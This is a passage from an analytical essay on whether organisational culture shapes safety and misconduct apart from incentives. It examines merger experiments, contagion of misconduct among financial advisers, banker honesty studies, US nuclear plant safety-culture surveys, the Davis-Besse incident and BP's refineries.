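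Before each merger, the students forecast the merged firm's average time over the ten rounds. They had the full records of both firms, and the student left out of the merged firm would earn $10 for a forecast within 3 seconds of the actual average. The forecasts averaged 69 seconds, but the merged firms averaged 86. Of the 43 forecasts, 33 were too optimistic, even though the students had just seen how long it took to develop a language.

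The students also tended to blame people from the other firm. On a 9-point scale of competence at the task, the acquired employees rated their former partner 6.7 on average and their new manager 4.8. The employees who already knew the manager rated the manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2, although they recognized that the newcomer had the harder job. In one session, the manager kept telling a newcomer to look for coffee mugs. The newcomer asked whether the picture had a cupboard in the back, which the newcomer's old firm had used to identify it, and the annoyed manager replied, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!"

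There were only 11 acquired employees, and 3 of them rated the new manager above their former partner. People may also rate a partner they know more kindly. Still, the ratings suggest caution when staff at a merged plant complain that the other company's people are careless. Two careful crews that use different words and signals could each conclude that the other is careless.

### Branches of the same firm

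The brokerage Stratton Oakmont had a reputation for fraud before it was expelled from the US securities industry. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham's 2015 draft of *Is Fraud Contagious?* reports that many of its advisers then moved to other firms, where their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. The habit appears to have spread to people whose pay had not changed, although firms willing to hire from Stratton Oakmont may already have been lax, and honest colleagues may have left.

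Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) used mergers between financial advisory firms to deal with this problem. They counted a customer's complaint as misconduct if it led to a settlement of at least $10,000 or an arbitration decision against the adviser. The most common complaints include selling clients unsuitable investments, trading without their permission, and trading excessively to earn commissions.

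The researchers explain their method with two imaginary firms. Target Firm has branches in Atlanta and Boston, and Acquirer Firm has branches in Atlanta, Boston and Chicago. Advisers at Target's Atlanta branch have a history of misconduct, while everyone else has a clean record. When the firms merge, they combine their branches in each city. Acquirer's Atlanta advisers gain coworkers with a history of misconduct, its Boston advisers gain coworkers with clean records, and its Chicago advisers gain no coworkers from the merger.

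| Acquirer's branch | What happens in the merger | Record of the new colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | Combines with Target's Atlanta branch | Misconduct |
| Boston | Combines with Target's Boston branch | Clean |
| Chicago | Stays as it was | No new colleagues |

The question is whether Acquirer's Atlanta advisers now commit more misconduct than its Boston advisers. Both groups worked for the same firm before the merger, both had to get used to new colleagues, and any change to the merged firm's pay plan would apply to both. Comparing Atlanta only with Chicago would be less useful, because the upheaval of combining two offices might itself lead to misconduct.

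The researchers used new colleagues' records from before the merger to predict how advisers behaved after it. If they had compared everyone's behavior over the same period, they couldn't have told who was influencing whom.

Advisers were 37 percent more likely to commit misconduct if the merger gave them colleagues from a branch with a history of it. In the 2015 draft, only 1.14 percent of advisers at merging firms committed fraud in a three-year period. If the rate in the published data is similar, a 37 percent increase would mean about 16 advisers per thousand instead of about 11. In *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (2018), Dimmock and Gerken estimate that each case leads to an average of 0.59 more through its influence on colleagues.

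Atlanta might still differ from Boston in ways unrelated to the new colleagues. Its clients might be quicker to complain, or its supervisors less strict. The draft, which covers 483 mergers, reports that the result held when the researchers compared branches of the same firm in the same county, and that differences in supervision didn't explain it. These checks make the study considerably stronger than a comparison of different firms, though the researchers couldn't observe everything a branch manager does.

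### Is influence between colleagues culture?

Dimmock and colleagues suggest two main ways advisers could influence each other. An adviser may learn from new colleagues that misconduct is profitable, or how to avoid getting caught. An adviser may also absorb a branch's norms, such as intense competition or a lack of respect for clients. These norms are culture in the ordinary sense. Knowledge about misconduct is culture too if many people in the branch share it and teach it to newcomers, but not if one adviser passes it to a friend.

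Learning about misconduct also makes it harder to say that incentives stayed fixed. The Atlanta and Boston advisers have the same pay plan and formal penalties, but an Atlanta adviser who hears that clients rarely complain will expect a lower risk of punishment. As in the trust game, whether incentives stayed fixed depends on whether "incentives" includes what people expect.

Two results in the 2015 draft fit the idea that advisers adopt a group's norms. Advisers influenced each other more if they were of similar age or the same ethnicity, and when two branches combined, advisers from the larger branch influenced those from the smaller one more than the other way around. People may be more inclined to conform to a majority, or to people like themselves. But they may also talk more with people like themselves, and a larger branch has more people who could teach a trick. So the study shows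 that colleagues affect behavior, but not how much of the effect comes from norms.

Dimmock and Gerken add that honest colleagues rarely improve dishonest ones. One possible reason is that commissions reward some kinds of misconduct at every branch, so an adviser earns more by picking up a bad habit and less by dropping it. If so, colleagues can change behavior under fixed incentives, but mostly in the direction the incentives already favor. In a plant where shortcuts save time, mixing a careless crew with a careful one might likewise spread carelessness more than care. But financial misconduct is usually deliberate and profits the person who commits it, which isn't true of many unsafe habits.

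### Reminding bankers of their jobs

Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tried to isolate the effect of norms by changing only what people were thinking about (*Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, 2014). They randomly divided 128 employees of a large international bank into two groups. One group answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them. The other answered questions unrelated to work, such as how much television they watched.

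Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. A winning toss was worth about $20, and participants knew in advance which side would win. They received their earnings only if they had won at least as much as a randomly chosen participant in an earlier pilot study. Nobody could tell whether any one person had lied, but an honest group should report wins about 50 percent of the time.

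The bankers who had answered questions about television reported winning 51.6 percent of the time, while those who had answered questions about their work reported winning 58.2 percent of the time. Cohn and colleagues estimated that 26 percent of the second group had cheated. They concluded that the bank's business culture weakened its employees' honesty, since both groups faced the same payoffs and had been assigned at random.

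Questions about work might also have reminded the bankers of their bonuses. The researchers therefore compared traders and other core staff, who more often have competitive pay, with support staff. The questions had a similar effect on both groups. But with only about 60 people in each condition, the researchers could easily have missed a difference.

The researchers also asked 142 other bank employees to predict how many wins their colleagues would report. Reminding these employees of their work didn't change their predictions. So if the original effect was real, it probably didn't come from bankers expecting each other to cheat, whereas culture in the trust game works through expectations about others. The bankers reminded of their work did agree more strongly that social status depends on financial success, which would suggest a change in values instead.

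Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment at two commercial banks and found no significant effect at either (*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*). The table gives the share of tosses each group reported as wins, including two comparison groups from the original study.

| Participants | Number | Not reminded | Reminded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original bank | 128 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
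| Commercial bank, Asia Pacific | 620 | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Commercial bank, Middle East | 148 | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Employees in other industries (original study) | 133 | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Students reminded of banking (original study) | 222 | 57.9% | 56.4% |

The averages and spreads that Rahwan and colleagues published give rough 95 percent ranges for the effect. The range is a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 4 for the 768 commercial bankers together, and a rise of just above zero to about 13 points for the original bank. These ranges overlap, so the studies don't strictly contradict each other, but any effect at the commercial banks was probably much smaller than the original estimate of 6.6 points.

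The later study had weaknesses of its own. The maximum prize was about $140 instead of $200, and a word puzzle meant to check whether the reminder had worked showed no effect in the Middle East. The puzzle itself may have been flawed, since local bankers tended to complete "_ _ o k e r" as "cooker" instead of "broker". The selection of banks is a bigger problem. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, the researchers approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part.

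*Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019) reports the original researchers' reply that their bank had been involved in several prominent legal disputes, and that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to join a study of honesty. Rahwan and colleagues also suspected that only banks with a sound culture had taken part. That could explain the different results, but nobody can test this without access to the banks that refused.

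Collins (2022), in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, raises a more basic problem with the original data. Employees in other industries and students reported suspiciously many wins whichever questions they answered first. The bankers reminded of their work were about as dishonest as these groups, and the other bankers were unusually honest. Collins regards the original result as noise, although the data could also suggest that bankers are more honest than other people until they think about work. Collins also cites another experiment by Huber and colleagues in which finance professionals behaved more honestly in a financial setting.

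These results leave little reason to rely on the original finding. But they aren't good evidence that culture has no effect, because answering seven questions about a bank is very different from working there for years, as Collins also points out.

### Studies of many mergers

Other researchers have asked whether mergers go worse when the two companies' cultures differ more. Stahl and Voigt (2008), in *Do Cultural Differences Matter in Mergers and Acquisitions?*, combined 46 studies covering 10,710 mergers. Cultural differences affected how well the workforces integrated, whether the companies achieved the expected benefits, and how shareholders fared, but in different and sometimes opposite ways. The results also depended on how closely the two businesses were related and how the studies were designed. Björkman, Stahl and Vaara (2007) summarize the same analysis in *Cultural differences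 and capability transfer in cross-border acquisitions*, reporting that cultural differences explained only a small part of the variation in how well companies integrated.

Differences between merging companies can sometimes be useful. Stahl, Angwin and colleagues (2013), in *Sociocultural Integration in Mergers and Acquisitions*, suggest that companies may learn more from a partner that does things differently, and that people may resist changes less when the differences are obvious enough to prepare for. In an average across mergers, these benefits could partly cancel out the costs.

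*Meta-analyses of culture's consequences for acquisition performance* (Rottig, 2017) combined 24 samples covering 5,496 acquisitions. Larger differences in organizational culture were consistently associated with worse performance, while differences in national culture had mixed effects. This fits what happened to the student firms, but incentives were not held fixed in the real mergers.

Weber and Camerer attribute the troubles of the 1998 merger between Daimler-Benz and Chrysler largely to culture. Daimler-Benz had a formal management style and Chrysler a relaxed one. But the companies also had very different views on pay scales and travel expenses, which belong at least partly to incentives and budgets, so the merger doesn't isolate the effect of culture. Comparisons across countries have a similar problem because, as Björkman and colleagues note, national culture usually varies along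 with language, law and economic conditions. Combining studies doesn't remove these confounders when most of the studies share them.

Many of the measurements are also weak. Weber and Camerer point out that researchers often survey employees after a merger and ask them to recall what the companies were like before. People who left can't answer, and the halo effect may lead those who stayed to remember the companies as more alike if the merger succeeded.

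Even a perfect study of cultural distance would not show whether culture affects safety. Two careful companies could clash because they use different alarm codes and meeting habits, and two careless ones might get along very well. To learn whether a safety culture survives a takeover, researchers need to know how each company handled danger before the merger and what the new owner then did to budgets and managers. The mergers that formed today's BP and Boeing therefore need separate study.

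### Which results hold incentives fixed

Weber and Camerer's experiment is the cleanest evidence that a shared convention has an effect of its own, because they set the payoffs and tested the main alternative explanations. But the result applies to a simple code that participants had every reason to replace. Dimmock and colleagues provide the best evidence from real workplaces. They hold the firm's pay plan fixed and show that coworkers affect an adviser's behavior, though part of the effect may come from advisers learning what they can get away with. The banker experiment also held payoffs fixed, but its result is not robust enough to add much, and the large merger studies don't separate culture from incentives.

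The adviser study covers only three years after each merger, so it can't show whether the new behavior would last or whether the same incentives would eventually undo the change in culture. A comparable study of safety would need a merger in which some crews gained colleagues with a record of ignoring hazards while other crews at the same company did not. It would also need a measure of risk that the crews couldn't improve just by reporting less.

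## Why do nuclear plants under one regulator differ in safety?

US nuclear plants are a good place to look for an effect of culture on safety. They all have the same regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and today's commercial reactors all use one of two basic water-cooled designs. Plants must also report many small failures, and much of that record is public.

The plants still differ a lot. In 2010, unplanned emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, ranged from 0 to about 5 per 7,000 hours of operation. The number of safety complaints the NRC received from people working at a plant ranged from 1 to 66.

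Some of the difference between plants is luck. Plants averaged about one scram per 7,000 hours, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.0 even if every plant had the same underlying risk, so no survey could predict a plant's scrams in a single year very well. Complaints vary between plants far more than chance would explain.

### A survey of 63 sites

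In the summer of 2010, Morrow and colleagues invited about 100 randomly chosen people at almost every US plant to take an online survey, and got 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites. Respondents rated 110 statements, including one that "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" at their plant. The researchers dropped 50 statements that were unclear, repetitive or a poor fit with the rest. They averaged the answers to the remaining 60 at each site to measure what they called safety culture, though it is closer to safety climate. They then compared these averages with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and 2011.

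The table shows the correlations with the overall score. Negative numbers mean that plants with better scores had fewer problems, and correlations of −0.26 or stronger are statistically significant.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider weakness | −0.39 | −0.20 |
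| Those findings that concern human performance | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Those findings that concern identifying and fixing problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Unresolved patterns in those findings | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
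| Industrial accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are significant, when chance would produce about one, but the measures overlap, so the 13 results aren't independent. The overall score did not correlate significantly with industrial accidents in either year, which is another sign that personal injuries are a poor guide to process safety.

Morrow and colleagues report that the correlations tended to be stronger in the same year than a year later, which was true when they used the survey's nine themes together to predict each measure. But the overall score's correlation was stronger in the later year, 2011, for six of the 11 measures.

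### What a correlation of −0.4 means

A correlation of −0.4 means that the two measures share 16 percent of their variation, which is the square of the correlation. If both measures follow a bell curve, the plant with the better survey score in a randomly chosen pair will have the better safety record about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. With only 63 sites, the true correlation could plausibly range from about −0.2 to −0.6.

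For scrams in 2010, the correlation implies that a plant scoring one standard deviation above average on the survey would have had about 0.6 scrams per 7,000 hours instead of 1.05. If culture caused that difference, its effect would be large, but judging a single plant by its score would be risky.

The plants' cultures also differed less than their average scores might suggest. The published statistics imply that only about 6 percent of the variation in people's overall scores was between plants. The rest was between people at the same plant, partly because some people rate more generously than others. The plant averages were still fairly stable because each combined scores from about 46 people.

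### What the survey can't separate

Some of the survey's questions are about structure and incentives, so a plant could score well because it rewards people for reporting problems and trains them properly. The longest section, on management's commitment to safety, includes a question about whether people are "routinely rewarded" for reporting safety issues. Another section is about the quality of training, which depends partly on the budget. Training had the strongest correlation with scrams in 2010, at −0.46, but almost none in 2011.

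Poor performance may also lower the scores. Workers who have just been through several emergency shutdowns may rate their managers more harshly, which would be an example of the halo effect. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, which the Idaho National Laboratory prepared for the NRC, treats the link between employees' complaints and human performance as two-way.

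Using the 2011 results helps only partly, because a plant that does badly one year often does badly the next. Suppose survey scores correlate at −0.4 with scrams in 2010, and scrams in 2010 correlate at 0.6 with scrams in 2011. Survey scores would then correlate at −0.24 with scrams in 2011 even if they added no information beyond the 2010 scrams. Morrow and colleagues didn't adjust for this.

This explanation fits complaints, impurities and lost output less well, because their correlations with the survey grew stronger in 2011. Perhaps workers had noticed problems that didn't yet show up in the plant's record. But those problems could have been worn equipment or a shrinking maintenance budget, and the increases in correlation are also small enough to be due to chance.

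Another difficulty is that inspection findings depend partly on inspectors' opinions. When NRC inspectors find a fault, they can classify it as part of a wider weakness, such as a poor record of fixing problems. If inspectors and employees both think badly of a plant's management, that shared opinion will make the inspection findings and survey scores agree. Scrams and chemical impurities are better evidence because they depend less on anyone's opinion.

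Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO owns the survey data. Both organizations had promoted safety culture for years and had an interest in finding that it mattered. Still, the researchers published the weak correlations along with the strong ones and said their study couldn't establish causation.

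One result fits Andrew Hopkins's view that culture belongs to groups. Respondents' answers about their own responsibility for safety had little connection with performance, while their answers about colleagues and managers were more closely related to it. But almost everyone strongly agreed that safety was their responsibility, so there was little variation in those answers to compare with performance.

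### Surveys in other industries

The nuclear results are similar to those from other kinds of workplace. Morrow and colleagues cite three meta-analyses. Christian and colleagues (2009) found an average correlation of −0.39 between an organization's safety climate and outcomes such as accidents, across six studies. Beus and colleagues (2010) found −0.24 for injuries, across 11 studies. Clarke (2006) found a correlation of 0.22 in size when researchers compared climate with past accidents, and 0.35 when they measured climate first. The 0.35 is reassuring because later accidents can't have influenced people's answers about climate, but it comes from only six studies.

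Correcting these averages for imprecise measurement made them larger than the raw correlations. Morrow and colleagues reported raw correlations, so the relationship may be somewhat stronger at nuclear plants than elsewhere.

Safety climate correlates more strongly with how safely employees say they behave, with correlations from 0.43 to 0.61. The same people often describe both the climate and their own behavior, which weakens this evidence. In a five-year study, Neal and Griffin (2006) found that a group's safety climate predicted its members' motivation, which predicted safer behavior, which predicted fewer accidents the next year. Climate didn't predict the next year's accidents directly. This could mean that climate affects accidents through a series of weak effects, or that it matters less than people's behavior.

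Zohar (2000) came closer to holding structure fixed by comparing work groups within one manufacturing company. Groups with a better safety climate had fewer minor injuries over the next five months. However, the groups had different supervisors, and some may have done more dangerous work than others.

### Good and bad cycles

Two earlier University of Minnesota studies for the NRC looked for causes in a plant's history and finances instead of its employees' opinions. The first, *Organization and Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (Marcus, Nichols and colleagues, 1990), found that a utility's financial resources affected safety after a delay. So did learning from problems, which the researchers inferred from how safety changed after a plant reported violations and other incidents.

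*Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nichols, Marcus and colleagues, 1992) used data from 1985 and 1986 to predict safety at 58 plants in 1987 and 1988. The safety measures included scrams, failures of safety systems and workers' exposure to radiation. Past performance was the most consistent predictor. Finances, spending and business strategy also helped predict some measures. For example, the model for safety system failures included the utility's return on investment, its spending on supervision and engineering, and its use of other energy sources.

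Nichols and colleagues concluded that plants get drawn into "beneficent or vicious cycles" that they don't easily leave. For instance, a plant that keeps shutting down sells less power, which may leave less money to fix the cause. A plant can improve only if its managers recognize the problem, they have money to solve it, and the utility's executives aren't preoccupied with another business.

The cycles could also be cultural, since silence about faults leads to emergencies that leave managers less time to act on reports. But the statistical models included no measure of shared beliefs, so we can't tell from the Minnesota results whether past performance predicts future performance because of habits, old equipment or debt.

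In a repeat of the analysis for a later period, most of the models still worked as a whole, but the importance of individual factors changed. So the evidence that plants' good or bad performance persists is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation.

### Selling the reactors

Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. Regulators had set prices to cover a utility's costs. The new owners sold power at market prices, so they kept the savings when they cut costs and lost money whenever a reactor was shut down. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

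*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't. This comparison removes the effect of nationwide trends and of any lasting difference between the two groups. Safety improved after the sales, even though the sold reactors produced more power. Writing for the London School of Economics, Hausman reported declines in fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and "initiating events", which are sudden unplanned changes in a reactor's power. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

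Hausman's explanation is that owners had a strong incentive to prevent problems that could shut a reactor down, because a running reactor earned large profits in a competitive market. This incentive depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Profit alone gives owners too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because their liability for one is limited. An owner that expects to close a plant soon also has less to gain from repairs.

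In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reexamined the data on initiating events. After correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect. This effect wasn't statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. An effect of better incentives shouldn't depend so heavily on two years. Hausman's *Comment* (2019) responds to their criticisms, which apply to initiating events but not to the other measures.

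Hausman's 2011 working paper reaches the most defensible conclusion, that safety did not deteriorate and may have improved in some respects. This only weakly supports the claim that incentives explain the differences between plants. Incentives could still matter, because the pressures to cut costs and to avoid shutdowns may have roughly canceled out. The sales also brought new owners and managers, so even a large improvement could have been partly due to culture.

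### One regulator, many incentives

Plants under the NRC don't all face the same incentives. They have different owners and finances, and the NRC inspects plants more when their performance declines, so plants with bad records face more pressure to improve than plants with good ones.

INPO adds pressure from within the industry. Its review teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit and rate each plant, and a poor rating can raise its insurance premiums. Executives also care how their plants compare with others, and every owner knows that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all nuclear plants. Peer review spreads good habits between plants, but it also creates incentives, so researchers can't count its effects as purely cultural.

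State governments can change incentives too. In 1988 California agreed to pay the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant according to how much power the plant produced. Critics warned that this would reward production at the expense of safety, so the state created an independent committee to monitor the plant. Benson (2022) describes this arrangement in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* and also examines whether scrutiny before a reactor opened was related to its later safety.

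Benson studied 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020 and found that those whose operating licenses took longer to approve reported fewer safety events, after adjusting for age, size, ownership and other factors. A 1 percent longer license review was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer reports. Before a 1971 court ruling required fuller environmental reviews, license reviews averaged 21 months. For applications filed after the ruling, they averaged 82 months. Benson estimates that a difference this large corresponds to 42 percent fewer reports.

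Benson doesn't claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement. The time regulators took to approve construction had no such relationship with safety. Neither did the number of amendments to a plant's safety analysis, though one might expect a relationship if scrutiny led to better designs. But if two plants opened under different conditions, their safety records and survey scores could differ decades later for reasons that predate most of the current staff.

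Plants may also differ in how willingly their managers report events. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear stations made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but didn't make them take more care over safety. A plant may report more events only because its managers are more honest, so events that are hard to hide, such as scrams, are a more reliable measure of safety than counts of reports.

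### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's investigative agency, explains that cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still contained the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

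The NRC had asked plants with similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of 2001 or explain why they didn't need to. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency agreed to a compromise date of mid-February. According to NIRS, an antinuclear group, every other US plant like Davis-Besse had already found cracks.

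The plant had shown warning signs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the air coolers around the reactor needed cleaning nine times in 1999, after several years of needing none. Staff thought the reddish-brown deposits came from rust on the coolers themselves. They also believed that leaks were unlikely and that other plants would have the problem first because theirs was fairly new. The NRC called this attitude "complete denial", the magazine reports.

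FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, FENOC, investigated why nobody had understood the warnings. FENOC's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2002) attributes the failure to a focus on production that managers had established and a habit of doing the minimum to meet the NRC's requirements. The written programs for inspecting and cleaning the lid would have prevented the serious damage if staff had followed them. Staff had recorded many of the problems, but people at all levels underestimated them and treated symptoms instead of looking for causes.

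This suggests that culture contributed to the damage. The plant had adequate rules, and people's beliefs about leaks affected whether they followed them. But in FENOC's account, the problem began with managers who emphasized production, which also fits Hopkins's view that leaders' priorities produce culture. FENOC reached these conclusions after the damage was discovered, when it was easy to see what the deposits had meant.

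Production pressure can't fully explain why this plant did worse than the others, since every owner loses money when a reactor is shut down. Lax oversight may have contributed. Because the NRC considered FirstEnergy a "good performer" during the years when the corrosion was probably spreading, it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. The plant's inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid but didn't realize how serious it was.

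The aftermath gives some idea of how quickly a culture can change under severe pressure. The plant stayed closed for two years, and FirstEnergy had to satisfy the NRC before restarting it. Consultants visited in February 2003, 11 months after the discovery, and conducted 88 interviews. By then the company had funded the repairs, adopted new safety policies and encouraged staff to report problems. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) nevertheless concludes that none of the five features of a good safety culture was yet clearly evident. For example, some staff were still reluctant to take responsibility for problems, and efforts to learn from past mistakes weren't systematic.

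That is slower than Hopkins would lead us to expect, given how much the company stood to lose. But the consultants relied largely on people's perceptions, which may change more slowly than their behavior. The NRC declared in 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed the organizational problems behind the incident, but the habits could have changed at any point in the six years between the two assessments.

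## Did BP's refineries keep the safety cultures of their former owners?

In 2005 BP owned five US refineries that three other companies had previously built or run. If structure and incentives produce culture, having a single owner should have made the refineries more alike. But refineries with the same former owner should still have resembled each other if cultures persist.

The Baker Panel collected the best evidence. In May 2006, 14 months after the Texas City explosion, it asked employees and contractors at all five refineries to respond to 65 statements about process safety, and 72 percent of these workers did. The panel also interviewed more than 700 people and obtained BP's incident records. BP paid for this work, but *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* called it thorough, independent and credible.

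The table gives results for three of the statements from employees whose jobs probably exposed them to process hazards. The years are when BP took over each refinery.

| Refinery | Former owner | Say the culture encourages raising concerns | Reject the claim that workers don't bother to report minor incidents | Say short-term financial goals don't compromise safety | Major incidents, 2000–2005 | Near misses reported per year |
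| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cherry Point, Washington | ARCO (2000) | 95% | 77% | 83% | 1 | 295 |
| Carson, California | ARCO (2000) | 86% | 54% | 80% | 6 | 36 |
| Whiting, Indiana | Amoco (1998) | 87% | 62% | 69% | 18 | 507 |
| Toledo, Ohio | Sohio (1987) | 67% | 56% | 54% | 6 | 48 |
| Texas City, Texas | Amoco (1998) | 72% | 47% | 56% | 14 | 1,263 |

BP counted deaths, large financial losses and serious trouble with regulators as major incidents, so some of these incidents may have had little to do with process safety.

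### Does the pattern follow former ownership?

The panel concluded that the two former ARCO refineries had healthier safety cultures than the other three, and that these cultures seemed to predate BP. The survey only partly supports this. Cherry Point averages 85 percent over the three statements, Carson and Whiting 73 percent each, Toledo 59 percent and Texas City 58 percent. The ARCO pair is about 14 points ahead of the Amoco pair, but the two Amoco refineries also differ from each other by 14 points, and the two ARCO refineries by 12. The panel picked these statements partly because the refineries differed so much on them, so the gaps on most other statements were probably smaller.

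The ARCO refineries rank first and second only on the statement about financial goals, and chance alone would put them there one time in ten. That statement is also the one most directly about money, and the former owners had spent differently. Amoco cut yearly maintenance spending at Texas City by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, while ARCO paid for safety improvements at Carson shortly before BP bought it. The ARCO refineries may therefore have inherited equipment in better condition as well as better habits.

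The incident records don't follow former ownership closely either. Whiting had the most major incidents relative to its capacity, about 4.5 per 100,000 barrels a day over the six years, although its survey scores were as good as Carson's. Toledo had 4.0, Texas City 3.0, Carson 2.1 and Cherry Point 0.4. Carson had 1,039 pressure safety valves overdue for inspection in 2002, almost as many as the much larger Texas City refinery, which had 1,191.

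Near-miss reports are harder to interpret because they depend partly on honesty. Cherry Point reported eight times as many near misses as Carson, a slightly larger refinery with the same former owner. The panel suspected that Carson and Toledo were failing to notice or report many of theirs.

### What the refineries were like before BP

Nobody had given the survey before 2006, so the evidence that cultures persisted comes from what people remembered. Employees at Cherry Point described a close-knit workforce in a remote community and said many of them had helped build the refinery. They credited none of the refinery's safety culture to BP and worried that BP's programs would damage it.

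Carson's history counts against the idea of a lasting ARCO culture. Many employees said that safety there had been poor for most of the 1990s, when ARCO still owned the refinery. After three serious process safety incidents in 1998, the plant manager, Mike Hoffman, said there must be no more, promised that nobody would suffer for reporting a concern, and got money from ARCO to fix problems. By the time BP arrived in 2000, the culture was generally good. The culture BP inherited was therefore about two years old and came from a change in leadership and resources, as Andrew Hopkins would expect.

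Most employees at the Whiting refinery thought safety had improved since Amoco owned it. But they were still proud of a "can do" culture from the Amoco years, which meant keeping old equipment running on a small budget, and some admitted that people still departed from procedures to finish a job faster.

BP had owned Toledo for almost twenty years, much longer than it had owned the others, so Toledo should have been the refinery most influenced by BP. It had one of the two weakest safety cultures. That could mean BP's influence was bad, problems from the Sohio years had lasted, or the causes were local.

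Where a good culture lasted, BP may not have put much pressure on it. BP gave plant managers wide freedom, and for years it let each refinery keep its former owner's engineering standards. But some hourly workers at Carson said that BP cared more about the bottom line than ARCO had, so the pressure there may have increased somewhat without destroying the culture.

### Other differences between the refineries

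The refineries differed in many ways besides former ownership.

| Refinery | Opened | Capacity (barrels a day) | Plant managers since 1997 | Labor relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cherry Point | 1971 | 244,000 | 2 | No union, high trust |
| Carson | Late 1930s | 280,000 | 4 | Good |
| Whiting | 1890 | 400,000 | 5 | Mostly good, but tension with contractors |
| Toledo | 1919 | 150,000 | 5 | Hostile |
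| Texas City | 1934 | 470,000 | 9 | Hostile |

Size and age don't explain the survey results well. Toledo was the smallest refinery and had some of the worst scores, while Carson and Texas City opened in the same decade and scored very differently.

Turnover among plant managers fits the scores better than former ownership does. The refinery that had gone through the fewest managers had the best scores, and the one that had gone through the most had the worst. Employees at Toledo said that one leadership team had concentrated on cutting costs, the next on personal safety and the next on reliable equipment, so they found it hard to believe that any priority would last. But managers may also leave a refinery sooner because it is in trouble.

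Labor relations fit about equally well, although distrust between workers and managers is arguably part of a bad safety culture rather than a separate cause of it. At Texas City, many operators still blamed safety problems on Amoco's 1985 decision to abolish the job of chief operator, an hourly worker who supervised the others in a unit. Some said they had felt more comfortable reporting problems to chief operators than to supervisors. This grievance had lasted two decades, through a change of owner, but it was about a change in structure that may itself have kept discouraging reports.

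Carson also faced unusual pressure from regulators. Employees there said that an inspector from one of several state or local agencies might turn up almost any day, and the panel accepted that this made the refinery safer. No statistical analysis could separate the effects of this many possible causes with only five refineries to compare.

### What BP's structure explains

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board and Hopkins, whose 2008 book *Failure to Learn* is about the explosion, put more weight on decisions at the top of BP. They cite the budget-cut targets, the breakup of Amoco's central safety organization, and bonuses that rewarded low costs and few personal injuries. The board's recommendations also concern structure. It wanted BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, set up a better system for reporting incidents, and measure safety with new indicators.

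The panel describes BP as decentralized. After the Amoco merger, BP outsourced much of its refining technology work, several hundred engineers left, and the central group that gave refineries technical support shrank to as few as 35 people. Plant managers were responsible for their plants' profits and losses, and their bonuses depended largely on yearly targets. Through 2005, the only safety indicators in the refineries' business plans were two measures of personal injuries. A manager could therefore save money that year by putting off an inspection, while any harm might not appear for many years.

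But all five refineries were under this system, including the budget-cut targets and the general bonus rules, so it can't by itself explain why Cherry Point was so much better than Texas City. It can help explain weaknesses that the refineries shared, such as tolerance of serious departures from safe practice.

A defender of the structural view could reply that the same 25 percent cut does more damage at a refinery that has already had seven years of cuts, as Texas City had, than at one in good repair. That is plausible, but the panel didn't see the detailed budget requests it would have needed to check.

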